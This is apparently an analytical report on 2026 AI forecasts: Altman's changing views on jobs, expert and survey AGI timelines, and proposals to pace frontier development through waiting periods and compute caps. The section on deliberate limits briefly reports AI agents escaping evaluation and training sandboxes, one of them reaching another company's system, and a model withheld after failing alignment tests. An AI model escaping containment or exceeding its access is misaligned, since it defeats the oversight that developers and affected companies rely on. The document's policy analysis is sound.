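Reviews of this research reach cautious conclusions. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford policy institute SIEPR, concludes that AI's overall effect on employment is likely to be small, but that it may be partly responsible for the hard job market new graduates face. Carollo and colleagues also see some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. A Brookings review concludes that it is too early to claim that AI has harmed particular groups.

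AI could harm young workers while barely changing total employment. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 make up 8 percent of the workforce and a fifth of them are in the most exposed occupations. A 13 percent fall in employment among that group would reduce the total by only 0.2 percent, which is too little to notice in national figures but still serious for the graduates who couldn't find work. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, such as programming, but higher interest rates may account for a good deal of the 13 percent fall.

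### Altman's changing view

Altman's expectations about jobs have become milder since 2025, although not steadily. In August 2025 he predicted that "some classes of jobs will totally go away" but called new graduates the luckiest in history (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the ‘luckiest’ kids in history*). A month later in Berlin, he talked about tasks rather than jobs.

Altman sounded more troubled in March 2026. According to Fortune, he said the balance between labour and capital would change if it became hard in many current jobs "to outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs AI models. He didn't think anyone knew what to do about that. He also expected that companies would very soon trust AI agents with tasks lasting days or weeks.

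By May he was telling the Stanford students that he was "much less of a even short-term jobs doomer". A few days later he told a conference in Sydney that he had expected AI to eliminate far more white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong about this" (Small, 2026, *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’*). Automatic replies on Slack and email had helped convince him that he had underestimated the human part of work. In July he pointed out that the four-hour working week that technology was supposed to bring had never arrived, and said people would be busier in a world with superintelligence, according to 凤凰网.

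In his August interview with David Senra, Altman went beyond his admission about the software industry and said everyone's timelines for AI adoption had been too aggressive. He compared AI users to people who kept renting films from Blockbuster when Netflix could already post them DVDs. He was partly glad of this inertia because he expected it to make the transition smoother, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026).

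He also blamed the products. AI reminded him of smartphones before the iPhone, when most of the technology existed but nobody had put it together in a way that changed people's habits. He felt limited more by how little the models knew about him and his work than by how intelligent they were. An agent that had read every internal message and customer complaint could help with decisions in ways today's chatbots can't.

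Altman has a commercial interest in calming fears about jobs, since angry voters could demand restrictions on his company. But the surveys support him on this point, and his admission that customers are slow to change their habits is unflattering to a company that needs its revenue to multiply. If he is right that habits and clumsy products are the main obstacles, a much better product could spread quickly, as smartphones did after 2007, and AI's share of work could rise far faster than it has since 2024.

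## What do forecasters outside the AI companies expect?

Most large surveys and forecasting panels give dates between 2033 and about 2050 for when AI will outperform people at nearly all work. These forecasts predate OpenAI's announcement on 20 May 2026 that one of its models had disproved a famous conjecture, and several well-known forecasters have since moved their estimates much earlier. AI company leaders have lately predicted AI's abilities better than most outsiders have, but their inside knowledge is more useful for predicting next year than for predicting 2030.

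### Why one survey gives both 2047 and 2116

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. In 2023 it received answers from 2,778 people, a response rate of 15 percent, according to its *FAQ*. Their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave the same chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2116, Grace and colleagues reported.

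Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. The 774 researchers who answered the question about all occupations had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about such a job will probably give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general.

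The dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Each researcher gave three pairs, each made up of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves, and that both steps require judgement. For example, if three researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 90, 20 and 10 percent, the average is 40 percent and the median is 20 percent.

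A year earlier, the same survey had given 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats these shifts as part of a general move towards earlier dates. The shifts also show how little the researchers knew, since a forecast that can move by 48 years in one year isn't reliable to the nearest decade.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a title that continues "sooner than we thought". But according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the median respondent still didn't expect AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI released its solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

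### A panel that forecasts its own opinion

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It also surveys superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

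The Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much as a person. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median date of 2047.

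People who quote the 2050 date often leave out the condition attached to it. Multiplying the experts' median answers gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. The chance wouldn't reach 50 percent until the late 2050s.

The date also marks when the panellists agree, which could be years after the system arrives. People have been arguing since September about whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and a panel could argue for just as long about its successors.

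The Institute asked its expert panel what share of the panel would pick the "rapid" AI scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, and the average expert answered 23 percent. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reported this as a 23 percent chance of the scenario happening by 2030. But someone certain that progress would be slower would also have answered 23 percent if they expected that share of colleagues to disagree. The Institute later corrected its own wording.

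The panel's software forecasts are much closer to METR's trend. The median expert expected AI to reach 80 percent success on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Recent measurements suggest 2027. Both groups therefore expect roughly 20 years between this milestone and AGI. They may be right that ordinary jobs are much harder to automate, but developers would have a long time to work on the problem.

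### Metaculus and the AI Futures Project

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. Nearly 2,000 people have answered its question about AGI, which it defines by four conditions. In February 2026, their combined forecast was a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

The AI Futures Project is a small group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a member who used to work at OpenAI, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). An automated coder is an AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*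 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the group's dates moved only slightly earlier over the summer.

The November update was a much bigger shift. It concerned a harder milestone, AI researchers so good that a company would choose them over the world's best human team working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50 percent chance before 2029, the earliest forecast in the group. By 10 November the whole group thought it likely in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

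METR's assessment of Anthropic influenced the group most. Even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress so much by November. Several simple extrapolations then gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

One of those extrapolations relies on employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up, and Lifland and colleagues admit these estimates may be too high. In METR's early-2025 study, people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points (METR, 2026). Employees at a company where everyone uses AI all day can share the same mistaken impression.

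### Why Patel changed his mind

In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel published the essay "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner", in which he gave AI models' lack of continual learning as the reason. On the Limitless Podcast he had suggested a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2040. Even in early 2026 he would probably have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away.

On 13 November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel also forecast that AI would be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

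Patel's main reason was mathematics, where AI solved hundreds of hard problems through persistence and by connecting ideas from distant fields. He thinks much AI research calls for the same abilities. His example is the transformer. Researchers already knew about attention, its central mechanism, and a friend of his at an AI company argues that they could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If many similar combinations of known ideas remain untried, tireless AIs should find them quickly.

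Patel also argues that solving well-defined problems is worth more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians mostly want new concepts, and they value a proof largely for the understanding it brings. An AI company is happy with a training method that works, even if nobody understands why.

Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. His argument is strong for AI research but weaker when he extends it to every other field, because a company can measure whether a model trains more efficiently but has no comparable measure of good management or medical judgement. Experiments also need chips and time, unlike most proofs.

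In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says it is "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because models still lack basic learning abilities. His forecast therefore depends on AI systems finding a way to give models those abilities, which human researchers have so far failed to do.

### Why Erdil still says 2040

Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo released on 27 November. Erdil used to work at Epoch AI and co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. He is now a researcher at Google DeepMind, so he is no longer an outsider.

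Erdil doubts that better software alone can produce an explosion of progress. This would require AI researchers to keep finding much better ways to use a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data. Each improvement would have to make the next one easy enough to find, and this would have to continue through many tenfold gains in efficiency. He thinks there is too little evidence for such a long run of improvements. He gives a software-driven explosion a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 percent.

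If Erdil is right, progress will continue to depend on new chips, new data and changes across the economy. In April 2025 he and his co-founder, Tamay Besiroglu, compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, according to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. That revolution required changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower.

Erdil's 2040 date for full automation is late only compared with other forecasts in this debate. He expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the online shop Steam in 2027, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed that same year. In April 2025 he thought AGI was about three decades away, so if he means much the same thing by AGI and full automation, his forecast has moved about 15 years earlier.

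Other forecasters have considered a milder version of the same question. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, specialists in AI forecasting gave a 20 percent chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would triple the pace. Superforecasters gave 8 percent, or 18 percent if AI came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic has already doubled, though from a more recent starting point.

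The next year or two should help settle the argument. If AI does nearly all the research at a leading company but progress is only two or three times as fast as before, Erdil will look right. If progress is ten times as fast with roughly the same chips, his 2040 date will be very hard to defend.

### Which forecasts are out of date?

| Forecaster | When | Event | 50 percent date |
|---|---|---|---|
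| Grace and colleagues, 2,778 researchers in all | 2023 | Machines beat people at every task | 2047 |
| The same survey, 774 researchers | 2023 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2116 |
| Metaculus, nearly 2,000 responses | February 2026 | AGI, on four conditions | 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
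| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues, six authors | November 2026 | AI researchers better than the best human team | 2027 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030, no probability given |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

The Institute's survey closed nine days before OpenAI announced the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, and the other surveys in the table are older. All of them also predate METR's assessment of Anthropic.

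The forecasters who updated in the autumn changed their forecasts substantially. Patel brought superintelligence forward by at least several years, and the AI Futures Project moved its date for automated research by a year or more in three months. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, now sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows down.

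But people are more likely to write about their views when they change them, so these cases probably exaggerate the general shift. The Institute's panel gives a better idea of how most forecasters behave. The Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A survey taken today would probably give earlier dates than the one in May, though the shift would perhaps be much smaller than Patel's.

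### Who has been more accurate?

Todd compared forecasts with about 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and experts were somewhat better. Company leaders, by contrast, were mostly a little too optimistic. Someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

Other evidence supports Todd's view of the experts. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that AI would solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one version of the test soon after the survey closed, according to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to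 reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July.

Forecasters who follow AI closely have a more mixed record:

- The 421 people who took part in AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) had a median date of 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task. They were about right on test scores for 2025 but too low on revenue, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.
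- *AI 2027* was too fast. Progress in 2025 on things its authors could measure went at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted, or 75 percent on later data, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, report.
- In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March Cotra thought this much too cautious. METR's November figure was 27 hours, on harder tasks, so the original forecast wasn't far off.

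Accuracy over one year is weak evidence of who is right about 2030. Among those 421 people, Epoch AI found that those who expected human-level AI after 2030 made slightly better predictions about 2025 than the rest, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will be able to do everyone's job.

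### Do chief executives know more?

Chief executives usually see models only shortly before the public does. For example, an unreleased version of Astra solved ten open problems in August, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September. Seeing a model a few months early is useful for forecasting the next year, but hardly helps with forecasting 2030.

Trends inside the AI companies are probably more useful. OpenAI kept its record of pretraining loss private for years. The AI Futures Project's November update is the clearest test of how useful such information is, because the project's forecasters already followed AI full-time and still moved their dates sharply after METR looked inside Anthropic. Altman has had that kind of information about OpenAI all along.

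Altman also has reasons to make AI's progress sound fast. Doing so helps OpenAI raise money for data centres and recruit researchers who want to work on something historic, and it would help sell shares in a stock market listing. A bold date also gets more attention than a cautious one. But he has a reason for restraint too, since frightening predictions about jobs could bring regulation.

Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, rejects the idea that insiders' warnings are a marketing stunt. After resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their views for the press, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Coxon had little reason to help his former employers. But he can vouch only for the insiders' sincerity, and because AI companies attract people who already expect rapid progress, sincere insiders could all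 overestimate how fast it will be.

Whether insiders or outsiders have been more accurate on similar questions depends on the subject. Insiders were far closer on mathematics. Altman said in June 2025 that systems producing novel insights would arrive in 2026, while the researchers surveyed six months earlier had expected AI to solve a major unsolved problem in the 2050s. The questions weren't identical, but that hardly explains a difference of almost 30 years. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also forecast rapid progress in mathematics. Marcus, who had no AI company to promote, wrongly called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

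Outsiders' forecasts about the economy have been more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says they were right. Altman admits that he expected AI to have eliminated far more office jobs. An AI executive can see how good the next model is but has no special insight into how quickly hospitals, banks and small firms will reorganise their work.

Company leaders' boldest claims have also done badly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by 4 September and counted only one as correct. The four misses included Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. The sample is tiny and the site deliberately picks the most prominent predictions, so this result doesn't contradict Todd's finding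 about leaders in general. The site also gives no credit for a forecast that comes true a year late.

Todd's rule of thumb is that events may take up to three times as long as a company leader says, though nobody has shown that it works for longer forecasts. In February 2026, Amodei's hunch was that a "country of geniuses" was one to three years away. Applying the rule extends that to one to nine years, or 2027 to 2035. That range includes Metaculus's 2033 and Patel's 2030, but not Erdil's 2040 or the panel's 2050.

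## Could deliberate limits delay the date?

The waiting periods that AI companies have proposed would probably delay AI's progress by a few months, and stricter limits could delay it by a year or more. Altman mentioned no such limits when he gave his 2030 forecast in Berlin. Some other forecasters state explicitly that they assume none. For example, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028, "without any slowdown interventions".

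AI has already done important things that people couldn't, so limits can't delay Altman's forecast in its weak reading. Whether the middle and strong readings come true by 2030 still depends on what companies and governments decide, and Altman now argues for restraint.

### Altman's change of position

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop the creation of superintelligence, and that even a global surveillance regime might fail to do it. Altman still doesn't propose stopping for good, but in September 2026 he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

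Altman said that month that OpenAI must be willing to pause, slow down or withhold its most powerful systems until it can make a convincing case that they are safe, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). He said the company's biggest single wake-up call was an accident during an evaluation, when an AI system escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and got into another company's system.

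Altman went further on the Andreessen Horowitz podcast in December, saying he wasn't very confident that nothing would go wrong for people if developers "push the button" on full recursive self-improvement. Sanders quotes him as saying we will need "limits about how fast and how far that is allowed to go". Stanciuc reports that Altman, as a "natural-born tech accelerationist", regretted this conclusion.

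### OpenAI's proposed cap

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published a week before the podcast came out, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which is pretraining loss on a different scale. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

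Altman and Brockman don't say where that threshold should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. According to 凤凰网, Altman said on the podcast that OpenAI was discussing the details with other companies, and he was fairly optimistic that they would agree.

Perplexity alone is a poor basis for a cap because it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. A company could hold its base model at the limit and keep making the finished product more capable. Altman said the cap would also be tied to safety assessments, which might catch some of these gains. There isn't much time to design the cap, since at its 2026 rate OpenAI would reach Pachocki's next range of loss by about May 2027.

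An effective cap could matter far more than a waiting period. Altman wants to keep AI within a range people can understand and control, and a system that outperformed people at almost everything might well exceed that range. If every developer respected such a cap, the date for the strong reading would depend mainly on progress in safety, and trends in computing power would be little help in predicting it. Headlines say Altman predicts that AI will surpass humans, but he now wants the industry to hold off on such AI until it can show that people will stay in control.

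### Proposals to slow the research

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that 1,386 of them have now signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to use those tools yet.

Amodei published a more specific plan on 30 November. He considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators embedded in the companies, and limit how fast AI improves AI.

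Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which Amodei calls an experiment and may lengthen. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to the difficulty of balancing safety against investor pressure. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month.

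*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes instead to cap the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable. Companies would disclose how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In the paper's example, a company cuts this share from 64 to 19 percent and uses most of the freed chips to serve customers.

### Models the companies have held back

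Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training sandbox. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers probably waited only a few extra weeks.

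Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, which are programs that detect misuse. More than 100 employees are moving to safety and security work, including several of the most senior people who had been making the models more capable.

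The US government can hold models back too. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

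Holding back a release does little to slow research, because the company can still use the model itself. It may even speed research up, since chips that aren't serving customers can run experiments. But outsiders have to wait longer to test the model and judge whether a forecast has come true. Anthropic's postponed pretraining and OpenAI's September pause, by contrast, delayed the building of models.

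### How much time would a wait add?

If companies train a new generation every 8 to 12 months, four to six generations remain before the end of 2030. Four waits of 60 days add up to 8 months, and six waits of 90 days add up to about 18 months.

Those totals assume that research stops during each wait, which Amodei's plan doesn't require. Researchers would carry on with the previous model, so they would lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them:

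delay per generation = length of wait × (1 − 1/s)

Here s is the speed of research with the new model divided by its speed with the old one. If s is 1.2, the company spends a 60-day wait doing work that would have taken 50 days with the new model, so it falls 10 days behind.

| During each wait | Four waits of 60 days | Six waits of 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Research stops completely | 8 months | 18 months |
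| Research continues, but the new model would have doubled its speed | 4 months | 9 months |
| Research continues, but the new model would have made it 20% faster | Just over 1 month | 3 months |

METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic doubled over several new models, so a single generation probably contributes less than a doubling. A realistic delay is therefore roughly one to nine months.

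A more detailed calculation gives a result in the same range. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research speeds up. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing could add "an extra year or two".

The details of a rule could shrink the delay further. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) prefers a version that would let a company keep training a model while it waits to use it. If the next big improvement depends mostly on a training run that occupies the chips for months, the wait may delay that improvement very little.

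Larsen and Dean estimate that their cap on computing power would delay an explosion of AI progress by about a year if the cap began in January 2027 at 15 percent. This is plausible because researchers can't run experiments without chips, even though they can replace a missing AI assistant with last year's version.

METR's trend projected that AI would reach a 50 percent success rate on software tasks that take a person a year between October 2028 and July 2030. A nine-month delay would move the earlier date to July 2029, still well before the end of 2030, and the later date to April 2031. Limits that cause a delay of this size would therefore make AI miss the 2030 deadline only if progress is already fairly slow.

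### Would everyone comply?

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For the same reason, one company can't delay AI progress for long by stopping alone. If the leader is three months ahead and stops for eight months, a rival will reach the same level after three.

The companies' behaviour so far is hard to interpret. Ben Horowitz, one of the podcast's hosts, told Altman that Demis Hassabis had described Google DeepMind as stepping back from recursive self-improvement because existing methods were already producing so much value. But on 29 November, a day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models, Constantin reports. Both accounts could be true if Hassabis meant only research without human direction. Anyone writing a rule to limit self-improvement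 would have to specify whether it also covered research directed by humans.

Enforcement is also harder for unreleased models than for products, because outsiders can see when a company launches a chatbot but not which internal model designed an experiment. annawang suggests that companies file a short digital fingerprint of each model's exact weights (its learned parameters) with an auditor, and use the model only for safety testing until the wait ends. The rule would cover every version of a model once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Someone would still have to judge what counts as "substantially", and companies would have a reason to dispute that judgment.

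Chinese developers set a limit on how long American companies can wait. Altman's forecast is about what models will exist, wherever they come from, so a Chinese model would fulfil it as well as an American one. Two arguments suggest that the United States could still afford some delay:

- Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, says the country's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which matters more than a lead of a few months in research.
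- Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. They would have weaker models to distil, which means training their own models on the outputs, and weaker methods to steal.

Both points make a wait of a few months look safe enough. They are less convincing for a delay of several years, which would give China time to build more chips and find its own methods. Parrack also considers the possibility that China pools its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate.

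An international agreement would ease the problem. Altman favours cooperation between the United States and China on safety rules, and Amodei welcomed the hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline does not let either country verify how the other trains its models, as an agreement could.

### Critics on both sides

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry shapes to suit itself (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The charge fits mandatory audits and risk assessments fairly well, because a company as rich as Anthropic can afford them more easily than a newcomer. It fits the waiting period less well, because the wait does the most harm to whichever company has the best model to hold back.

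Some supporters of regulation also distrust the companies. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution.

Other critics doubt that the companies mean it. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically wished for somebody with the power to slow AI down. When Anthropic floated a global mechanism for slowing AI earlier in the year, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The six-week delay is some evidence against his view, since Anthropic loses time in a close race. The 14-day wait is much weaker evidence, because Amodei recommends at least 60 days.

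Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, takes Amodei at his word but thinks he asks for too little. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. He would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

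Congress has shown little interest in any of these plans. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) says the September warnings ran into political intransigence, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception for the November ones. But Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for restrictions are growing. Jurkovic recommends lobbying the federal government for a drastic slowdown only after an accident roughly ten times as serious as the sandbox escape that alarmed Altman. Without such an accident, voluntary delays of weeks or a few months are much more likely than a legal limit that delays the industry by a year.
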